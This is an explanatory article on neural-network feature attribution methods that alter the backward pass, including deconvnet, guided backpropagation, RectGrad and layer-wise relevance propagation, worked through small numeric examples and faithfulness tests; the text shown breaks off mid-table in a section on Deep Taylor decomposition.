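# When explanation methods rewrite the backward pass, what do they still explain?

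## What a backward pass computes, and what it means to change it

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. They give each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a score meant to measure how much it matters to the output. The scores form an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap over the input. For a neural network, the way to get such a map that takes the least computation is a backward pass, which carries a signal from the model's output back to its inputs, layer by layer. Training a network already requires backward passes, so every deep-learning library implements them.

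Many well-known attribution methods leave the model's forward computation unchanged but alter the backward pass, so the result at the input is no longer a derivative of the output. The resulting maps often look cleaner than the derivative, and people have argued for a decade about what the maps still depend on. This matters more now because, according to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), researchers use attributions not only to draw heatmaps but also to correct spurious behaviour in models, steer what language models write and find the internal components behind a behaviour.

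### The forward pass and the chain rule

A layered network of the simplest kind multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats. The nonlinear function here is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With h₀ standing for the input x, layer l computes

hₗ = max(0, Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ).

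The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs the logits, which are the model's raw scores for each class or possible next token, before another function converts them to probabilities. Attribution methods mostly explain a logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason for this choice in its work on generating images to suit a chosen class. The probability of a class can be raised just by lowering the scores of all the others, so using the logit keeps the focus on the chosen class.

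The true gradient is the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to each input, and it measures the effect of a tiny change. If the derivative for one pixel is 2, then brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the logit by about 0.002. The chain rule obtains all these derivatives at once by running through the layers in reverse. A weight matrix passes the signal back through its transpose, so each unit collects from every unit it fed, in proportion to the same weights. A ReLU has derivative 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so on the way back it works as a mask. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the whole computation as a product of matrices, which for a network with n layers and a linear last layer comes to

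∂fₖ/∂x = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ … Mₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ vₖ.

The product runs from right to left, so the first layer's weights act last. The vector vₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, which selects the logit to explain. Each Mₗ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that was active in the forward pass and a 0 for every other unit. A unit's incoming signal is the value that reaches it from the layers above. The choice of class enters the product only through vₖ, and the input affects it only through the masks.

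A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden units receive 3 and −1, so only the first is active and f = 6. In the backward pass, the output weights send 2 to the first hidden unit and −3 to the second, where the mask turns the −3 into 0. The first unit passes its 2 to both inputs, so the gradient is (2, 2). If the backward pass had skipped the mask, the inputs would have received −1 and 5, but the output would still be 6.

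### Three questions for an attribution map

The gradient measures exactly how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Simonyan and colleagues made their saliency maps directly from it, using the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel.

A person looking at a heatmap may instead want to know how the output's value divides among the inputs. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivities address "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a division of the score addresses "what makes this image a car?" The simplest candidate is gradient × input, which multiplies the output's true gradient with respect to each feature by that feature's value. In a ReLU network without biases, these scores add up exactly to the output, because the network is linear while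 the masks stay the same. A method satisfies conservation when its scores at every layer add up to the output being explained.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) has an example in which ranking inputs by gradient and ranking them by contribution to the output give opposite orders, and both are right. An investor puts x₁ = $100,000 into one investment and x₂ = $1,000 into another, and the capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

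Conservation alone does little to determine the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to match. A rule that assigned the entire logit to the top-left pixel would satisfy conservation. Multiplying by the input also gives every pixel with value 0 a score of 0, so if black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

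The remaining question is how removing a feature changes the output. Ancona and colleagues answer it by setting one feature at a time to zero, running the model again and recording the drop in output. For the two-input network above, these questions have different answers.

| Input | Value | True gradient | Gradient × input | Drop in f when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
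| Both together | – | – | 6 | 6 |

Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 7, more than its original value, because this activates the second hidden unit, which the mask had excluded from the gradient. The drops from removing each input separately add up to 9, but removing both together lowers the output by only 6.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an even smaller example in which the gradient misses an effect. The function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), evaluated at x = 2. The ReLU receives −1 and is inactive, so f = 1 and the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. The gradient misses this change because of saturation. The function rises until x reaches 1 and is flat afterwards, and the gradient at x = 2 measures only the slope of the flat part. Gradient × input also gives x a score of 0 and attributes the entire output to the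 constant 1 in the formula. Whether that division is fair depends on the point of comparison, since relative to f(0), all of the change is due to x.

Removal is ambiguous too, because the result can depend on what replaces a feature and how many features are removed at once. Zero is one possible replacement, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists others, including the average over the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. The number of features removed can matter in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) documents cases where deleting two attention scores (the numbers that set how much one token draws on another) together does more damage than expected from deleting each separately, because the model compensates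 for the loss of either one while the other remains.

### Why researchers leave the true gradient

Another complaint about raw gradients, besides saturation, is that their maps of images look like speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while moving an image a very short distance in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might still be accurate, because the network might rely on scattered pixels.

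The problem gets worse with depth, at least in theory. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the correlation between a ReLU network's gradients at two different inputs. In a plain network with random weights, the correlation for a unit L layers below the output is 1/2ᴸ, or about one in 17 million at 24 layers. Each input activates about half the units in a layer, but only about a quarter are active for both inputs, so the fraction of one input's active paths that the other also uses halves with every layer. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L when the network also normalises and rescales its layers. The proof concerns networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the problem.

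Transformers have skip connections, so the worst of this result does not carry over to them directly, but their gradients can still be misleading. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found in *RelP* that for one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, gradient-based estimates of each component's effect had almost no correlation with the effects they measured by intervening.

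Each of these complaints can be addressed without a new backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues average the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Sundararajan and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies by the distance. On the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. Both methods apply the ordinary chain rule at every point, but they need many passes, while a changed rule may need only one.

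### What a surrogate rule is

A surrogate rule replaces the chain rule at some layer of the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Ancona and colleagues give a general recipe for one large group of these rules, which replaces the derivative of a nonlinearity with another function of the same unit's values. Their TensorFlow example takes five lines of code. Other rules change different parts of the chain-rule product. Guided backpropagation also discards negative incoming signals at each ReLU, and layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output's value among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

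On language models, the usual tool for changing the backward pass is the stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a computed quantity as a constant in that pass. Programmers also call this detaching, after the PyTorch command. For example, f(x) = x² at x = 3 has value 9 and derivative 6. If we write the same function as x times a detached copy of x, the forward value is still 9, but the backward pass treats the copy as a constant 3 and returns 3 as a surrogate for the derivative. Multiplying the surrogate by the input gives 9, which matches the output exactly, while gradient × input gives 18. But raising x to 3.01 raises f by about 0.06, as the true derivative predicts, and the surrogate predicts only half of that. The changed rule is therefore better for dividing the output among the inputs but worse for predicting the effect of small changes.

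Changing the backward pass can also make the result depend on how the function is written. At x = 3, the backward pass gives 6 if squaring is a single operation, but 3 if it is a product with one factor detached, even though both programs give the same output for every input. The true gradient is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and criticize layer-wise relevance propagation for lacking it.

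Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a network with such rules installed as a replacement model, which keeps the original's forward pass but has a modified backward pass. They use it to look for circuits, small sets of components that are responsible for a behaviour. Circuits can be very small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one of about 100 neurons that is enough to control how a model handles subject–verb agreement. The attribution method affects which components are found. Li and Subramani ran a surrogate-rule method and a method that averages true gradients on the same tasks, and the two circuits for a task shared on average only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that the averaging method found for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 56%. The two methods differ in more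 than the backward rule, so the rule may not account for all of the difference between their circuits.

### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the model's computation. A sharp, plausible heatmap is poor evidence of faithfulness. Researchers have devised several tests for different kinds of agreement.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test parameter sensitivity, or whether an attribution map changes when the model's weights change. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and compare the maps from before and after. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized cannot help anyone debug the model. In a second test, they train another network on shuffled labels and check whether its maps differ from those of the network trained on the correct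 labels.

To test class sensitivity, Sixt and colleagues take a single model with its weights intact, compute one map for the correct class and another for a randomly drawn class, and measure how much the maps differ. Only vₖ in the matrix product above changes between the two. Some similarity is legitimate, since the model may well use the same pixels to identify two breeds of dog, but a method that returns the same map for every class cannot explain why the model preferred one of them.

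We learn more when a map fails either test than when it passes. If we reversed every sign in the true gradient, the resulting map would respond to new weights and new classes as strongly as the original, but it would give the wrong direction for every effect.

Agreement with interventions is a more demanding standard. For internal components, the usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another input, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in output. Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects using one backward pass. It multiplies each activation's difference between the two inputs by the backward signal at that activation, which can be the true gradient or a surrogate. The test is how well these estimates correlate with the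 effects measured by activation patching.

For input features, Ancona and colleagues drew random sets of n features and compared the sum of the features' scores with the change in output when all n were set to zero. They proved that none of the methods they studied, including single-feature removal, can match the measured change for every n unless the network behaves linearly. A good test result therefore holds only for the intervention tested. A rule that predicts the effect of patching one component may still predict poorly what happens when twenty pixels are deleted together.

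## Deconvnet and guided backpropagation: discarding negative signals

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation are surrogate rules that researchers devised in 2013 and 2014 to look inside image classifiers. Both follow the chain rule everywhere except at the ReLUs, where they discard negative incoming signals. Their maps are much sharper than the true gradient, but a pixel with a positive score may lower the output.

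The classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Many of these networks have max-pooling layers, which divide a feature map into small regions and pass on only the largest value from each.

### Deconvnet

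Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which image patterns activate the units in a network's middle layers. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed as pictures, but deeper filters act on other feature maps. They turned to the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which was originally designed to learn features without labels. Their version applies a trained classifier's filters in reverse and does no learning itself.

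The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on an image. The user picks one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. The deconvnet carries this single value down to the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position where max-pooling found its maximum. The forward pass records these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches.
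2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the transpose of the layer's filters.

Zeiler and Fergus justified the second step by arguing that a valid reconstruction of a layer's activations should not be negative, because a ReLU's output is never negative. Their argument did not involve derivatives.

Simonyan and colleagues then compared deconvnet with the chain rule and found that they differ only at the ReLUs. Both pass a signal back through a convolution by applying the transposed filters. Unpooling with switches also matches the chain rule, because only the largest value in each pooling region affected the output. At a ReLU, the chain rule passes the incoming signal r if the ReLU's forward input z was positive, whereas deconvnet passes r if r is positive, regardless of z.

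Because deconvnet ignores z, the image can affect the map only through the max-pooling switches. In a network without max-pooling, deconvnet therefore gives a unit the same map for every image, apart from its overall scale.

### Guided backpropagation

The network in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) had no switches, because it used convolutions with a larger step between positions instead of max-pooling. This replacement did not reduce accuracy on several benchmarks. Deconvnet still produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but it failed for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explained this by invariance. A unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many patterns that look different, so no single picture can represent it. The map for a high-layer unit therefore has to depend on the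 image.

Springenberg and colleagues restored the forward mask, because it depends on the image, and kept deconvnet's filter. Under guided backpropagation, a ReLU passes the incoming signal only if z and r are both positive. They wanted to block negative signals because these belong to units that lower the activation under study. They acknowledged that neither deconvnet nor their own method computes a true gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same combination of filters in *Salient deconvolutional networks* and called it DeSaliNet.

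### An example with three hidden units

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to compare the rules:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 3h₃

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units have values 3, 1 and 0, so f = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. Each hidden unit receives its output weight as the backward signal. It multiplies any signal it passes back by its input weights, and the map is the sum of the results across units.

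| | Forward value | Incoming signal | Passed by true gradient | Passed by deconvnet | Passed by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Map (x₁, x₂) | – | – | (−1, 3) | (−2, 4) | (1, 1) |

The guided map gives x₁ a score of 1, the same as x₂. But raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers f from 1 to 0.9, and setting x₁ to zero raises f to 4. The sign is wrong because the gradient of f with respect to x₁ is 1 through h₁ and −2 through h₂, and guided backpropagation discards the −2.

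Both signs in deconvnet's map are correct here, but only because it sends a signal through h₃, which is inactive and doesn't affect f at this input. Since the network has no pooling, deconvnet's map is (−2, 4) at every input. This is the true gradient for positive inputs where x₂ is larger than x₁, because h₃ is active there and h₂ is not.

Suppose the same hidden units feed a second logit, g = 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃, which equals −1 at this input. Its true gradient is (−5, 9), so x₁ lowers g as well, and its effect relative to that of x₂ is stronger than it is for f. The guided map for g is (2, 2). Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which would make the guided maps for f and g identical. The logits differ most in how they weight h₂, and guided backpropagation discards that unit's signal both times. Deconvnet's maps for the two logits do differ, but its map for g is (1, 3), which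 has the wrong sign for x₁.

### Evidence against the output, and double negations

The true gradient is a sum over active paths from an input to the output, with each path contributing the product of its weights. Guided backpropagation drops every path that passes through a ReLU where the backward signal is negative. That signal is the total over all paths from the unit to the output, so whether a path is kept depends on other paths as well as its own weights. In a deep network, this filtering repeats at every layer.

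A guided map leaves out the evidence against an output and also loses some of the evidence for it, because an input can raise the output by lowering a unit that lowers the output. In the example, the true gradient for x₂ is 3, and 2 of that comes from x₂ lowering h₂. The guided map keeps only the 1 that comes through h₁.

The saturating function introduced earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is a double negation. Its output rises with x until x reaches 1, but the backward signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard this negative signal, so they give x a score of 0 whatever its value.

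The maps can still contain negative scores, such as deconvnet's −2 for x₁, because no ReLU follows the final multiplication by the first layer's weights. A negative score means that raising the pixel would lower some first-layer units whose signals passed the filters. The score excludes units whose signals the filters removed.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the loss of negative signals into a formal objection. Their sensitivity axiom concerns an input and a baseline that differ in one feature only. If the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Their counterexample is

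f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 2. x₂ affects the output only through ReLU(x₂), where the backward signal is never positive, so both methods give x₂ a score of 0 at every input.

The true gradient also violates the axiom, as the saturating function showed at x = 2, but it does so where the function has become flat. In the counterexample, the function is not flat at (3, 1), and the true gradient there, (1, −1), correctly gives the effect of x₂. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation miss this effect even though it is present for arbitrarily small changes in x₂. Multiplying their scores for x₂ by the input, or by the distance from a baseline, would not help because the scores are zero.

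### Is the map a gradient of some other function?

Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the true backward pass is linear in the incoming signal, even when the forward pass is not linear in the input. The gradient of f − g therefore equals the gradient of f minus the gradient of g. Rules that discard negative signals lose this property. Doubling the incoming signal still doubles the map, but reversing its sign changes which units pass a signal back.

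This matters when explaining why a network scored one class above another. In the example, the margin between the logits is f − g = −h₁ + 5h₂ + 2h₃. Its true gradient is (4, −6), whether computed directly or by subtracting the gradient of g from that of f, so raising x₁ widens the margin. Applying guided backpropagation to f − g gives (5, −5), which has the right signs. But subtracting the guided map for g from the guided map for f gives (−1, −1), which suggests that raising x₁ would narrow the margin.

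A map that is not the gradient of f could still be the gradient of another function, and would then have an exact meaning for that function. With a single hidden layer, such a function exists. The guided map for f is the gradient of h₁ + 3h₃, the same network with its negative output weight deleted. At the input (2, 1), this reduced network outputs 3, while f outputs 1. Deconvnet's constant map (−2, 4) is also the gradient of a function, the linear function −2x₁ + 4x₂.

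A second layer of ReLUs can make this impossible for guided backpropagation, as Sundararajan and colleagues' function shows. Its guided map is (1, 0) where the output is positive and (0, 0) everywhere else. A function F with this gradient would have to equal x₁ plus a constant in the first region and be constant in the second. For positive x₂, the regions meet along the line x₁ = 1 + x₂. Since x₁ varies along that line, the two expressions cannot agree at every point on it, so F cannot be continuous. Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so the scores are not the sensitivities of any such network, even a modified one.

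### RectGrad

Some researchers responded to noisy gradients by discarding even more of the backward signal. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise arises because irrelevant features, such as background texture, get through the ReLUs in the forward pass. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation by its incoming backward signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Each layer's threshold is set at a chosen percentile of that layer's products. For their comparisons on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used the 98th percentile, which lets through only about the top 2% of units. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

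Kim and colleagues used a small example to explain why they rejected thresholding the signal alone. In the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0, the largest signal, 1000, belongs to a₄, which is zero and contributes nothing. The products of signal and activation are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad keeps a₂. A rule based on absolute size would keep a₃, which has by far the largest influence. Kim and colleagues rejected that rule too, because a classifier picks the class with the largest logit and they wanted to find the units that raise the logit most.

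RectGrad therefore discards negative evidence deliberately, and guided backpropagation discards it too. Kim and colleagues proved that with τ = 0, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores set to zero at the end. In the three-unit example, the products are 3, −2 and 0, so any threshold from 0 up to just below 3 keeps only h₁. The final scores are (2, 1), and x₁ again gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

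In large networks most activations are zero, and so are most of the products. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why their maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, where τ stays close to zero. Above the 80th, the maps became sparser. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map first covered the insect and nearby plants, then narrowed to the spots on the wings above the 95th percentile.

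Experiments also provided quantitative evidence. One covered the top left corner of every training image with random pixels, which could not help with classification. The true gradient still gave the corner nonzero scores, while RectGrad gave it very little. Another replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest with a constant, trained new classifiers on the altered images, and averaged the results over several fractions of removed pixels. On a measure where lower is better, RectGrad scored 0.338 and guided backpropagation 0.427. The true gradient scored 0.446, no better than the 0.444 for a random ranking.

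RectGrad is evidently good at finding pixels that a classifier doesn't need. When Kim and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels instead, the methods were much closer, with 0.539 for RectGrad and 0.556 for a random ranking. Because they trained new networks, the results show which pixels contain information about the class, and these may not be the pixels the original network used. Neither experiment tests whether a highlighted pixel raised or lowered the output.

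RectGrad's last step multiplies by the input, so RectGrad has the same bias as gradient × input against pixels whose stored values are near zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) recommends leaving out this multiplication.

### Do the maps show what excites a unit?

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation were designed to show which pattern in an image excites a chosen unit, a narrower purpose than explaining a classifier's decision. Their inventors cited the clarity of the pictures as an advantage. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on VGG-16, a popular image classifier, and judged the guided maps the sharpest.

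Deconvnet was useful for this purpose. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to the architecture that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition and saw artifacts in the second layer, which they traced to the first layer's large step of 4 pixels. They reduced the step to 2, made the first-layer filters smaller and got better classification accuracy. In another case, the image patches that most strongly activated one feature map seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

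Zeiler and Fergus also tested their pictures by moving a grey square across an image and recording the activity of the high-level feature map that responded most strongly to the image. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvnet picture showed. They illustrated this with only three images, but it is direct evidence that the pictures can locate what a feature map responds to. In one of the three, the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel, so a picture of a feature map may not explain the classifier's decision.

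Guided backpropagation did well and deconvnet did badly in a much larger test of location. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. On almost 40,000 questions about a single object, they measured what fraction of each map's total score fell on that object. The average was 0.58 for guided backpropagation, 0.49 for the true gradient and 0.18 for deconvnet. For questions about large objects, the true gradient scored higher than guided backpropagation, at 0.82 compared with 0.76. Arras and colleagues converted all scores to positive numbers first, so a map with every sign wrong could do as well as a correct one.

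Sharper maps did not locate objects better in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments either. They used maps from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs. The average overlap with the correct outline was 57.1% for the true gradient, 55.6% for the guided rule and 48.3% for deconvnet. A fixed blob that ignored the image reached 46.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that their segmentation software worked better with diffuse maps than with sharp ones, which may have lowered the guided rule's score.

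Mahendran and Vedaldi directly tested whether the maps show what excites a particular unit, which is a separate claim from finding the object. They ran AlexNet on one image and kept its ReLU masks and pooling switches fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The maps barely differed, especially for deep layers. They concluded that the masks and switches largely determine the map and that the choice of unit has little effect.

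This casts doubt on the usual way of presenting the maps. Researchers typically search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most strongly and then compute maps for those images, so the images are already related to the unit before the backward pass. If the maps for one unit all show dogs' faces, the selection of images may account for most of that, and maps started from a different unit might have looked much the same.

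The good result for guided backpropagation on the computer-generated scenes is compatible with this finding. In that network, the question is an input to the forward pass and affects which units are active. The masks can therefore make the map highlight the right object, even if the choice of output has little effect.

Researchers disagree on whether the true gradient has the same weakness. Mahendran and Vedaldi included it in their test and saw little change there too. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed maps for several logits of VGG-16 and found that the true gradient changed greatly from one logit to another, while the deconvnet and guided maps stayed almost the same. Both groups judged the maps by eye, and they used different networks. They agree that deconvnet and guided backpropagation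 have this weakness. Nie and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is that both methods partly reconstruct the input image.

Even for a single unit on a well-chosen image, discarding negative signals can hide what the unit responds to. Suppose f in the three-unit example is a unit inside a larger network. Its value is 1 at the input (2, 1) and 4 at (0, 1), so it responds to x₂ in the absence of x₁. The guided map at (2, 1) highlights both inputs equally. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects x₁ and x₂ together, although removing x₁ would quadruple the unit's activation.

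## Relevance rules: dividing the output among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of backward rules that divide the value of an output among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels count for and against a classifier's decision. They call the backward signal relevance. It starts as the value of the chosen output, and each layer passes all of it to the layer below, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

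Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints that many rules can meet. One such rule, which they gave as a warning, splits the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as it, so evidence against a class can look like evidence for it. They therefore also wanted the sign of each score to show whether the feature's contribution was positive or negative.

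### The basic rule

A unit j receives a contribution hᵢwᵢⱼ from each unit i in the layer below. These contributions and the unit's bias add up to zⱼ, the number that enters the ReLU. The basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The three-unit network from the discussion of guided backpropagation shows how this works. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 3h₃. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units contribute 3, −2 and 0 to the output of 1, and these contributions are their relevances. Unit h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it divides its relevance of 3 into 2 and 1. Unit h₂ received 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so it divides its relevance of −2 into −4 and 2. The totals are −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

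Gradient × input gives the same scores, because the true gradient here is (−1, 3). The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases, and the proof works backwards from the output. Suppose each unit j in some layer has relevance hⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the true gradient of the output with respect to hⱼ. This holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the gradient is 1. An active unit has hⱼ = zⱼ, so the denominator cancels and the unit passes hᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ to unit i. An inactive unit has zero relevance and passes nothing. Unit i therefore receives hᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active units, and by the chain rule that sum is gᵢ. Its relevance is hᵢgᵢ, so the same form holds in each layer down to the inputs.

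When a unit has a bias, we can include it in the denominator zⱼ or leave it out. If we include it, the scores still equal gradient × input, but a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the unit's relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. If we leave it out, the inputs receive all the relevance, but their scores no longer equal gradient × input.

Sixt and colleagues therefore classify the basic rule as a gradient method. In deep networks, its maps are speckled like gradient maps, which is one reason people prefer other rules.

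### Variants of the basic rule

Bach and colleagues proposed two variants because the basic rule can produce very large scores when zⱼ is close to zero. The ε rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding a constant ε if zⱼ is positive and subtracting it if zⱼ is negative. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, especially from units whose contributions nearly cancel.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones share α times the unit's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays unchanged. (Bach and colleagues wrote the condition as α + β = 1, with the opposite sign for β.) A unit with only positive contributions needs special treatment, because it would otherwise pass on α times the relevance it received.

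LRP's developers later added the γ rule, which multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares. With γ = 0, it is the basic rule. As γ grows, it approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, also known as the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

The table shows the result of each rule on the three-unit network. The value ε = 1 is large for such a small network, but it makes the loss of relevance easy to see. In the row for α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ has only positive contributions, so it divides its relevance as in the basic rule. Without that exception, the scores would add up to 3.

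| Rule | Relevance of h₁ | Relevance of h₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | −2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

We can test these scores by removing inputs. Setting x₁ to 0 raises f from 1 to 4, a drop of −3, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to −2, a drop of 3. The basic rule gets both signs right and matches the drop for x₂ exactly. The positive-only rule gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂, even though x₁ lowers the output. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so we can't use conservation to choose between them.

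The γ rule gives answers between these two. The score of x₁ is −2 at γ = 0, reaches zero at γ = ½ and then turns positive. A user who raises γ to get a cleaner map may therefore reverse the sign of a feature's score without being able to tell from the total.

Excitation backpropagation (Zhang et al., 2018) derives the positive-only rule from a random walk. The walk starts at the output and steps back from unit to unit, choosing each step with probability proportional to its positive contribution. An input's score is the probability that the walk ends there. In the three-unit network, the walk must go from the output to h₁, the only unit with a positive contribution, and from there it reaches x₁ with probability 2/3 and x₂ with probability 1/3. These are valid probabilities for the walk, but they leave out how x₁ lowers the output through h₂, which the walk can never visit.

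### The Deep Taylor justification

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) made the most influential argument for the positive-only rule in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They wanted maps that satisfy conservation and contain no negative scores. They acknowledged that the second condition assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. They also noted that a map can meet both conditions and still be useless.

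Their argument begins with a local expansion. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line formula. Montavon and colleagues choose a root point x̃, a nearby input where the output is zero, so that

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each term of the expansion becomes the score of one input. Ideally, the root point is the input image with only the detected object removed. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with an image in which a building is blurred but the trees and sky around it are unchanged. Finding such a point for a whole deep network is slow and may fail, so they expand the relevance of each unit separately, as a function of the layer below.

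The next premise concerns the choice of root point. Even a single unit has many. Unit h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ when it is active, so every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root, and each root divides the unit's value of 1 differently:

| Root point for h₂ | Distance from the root to (2, 1) | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
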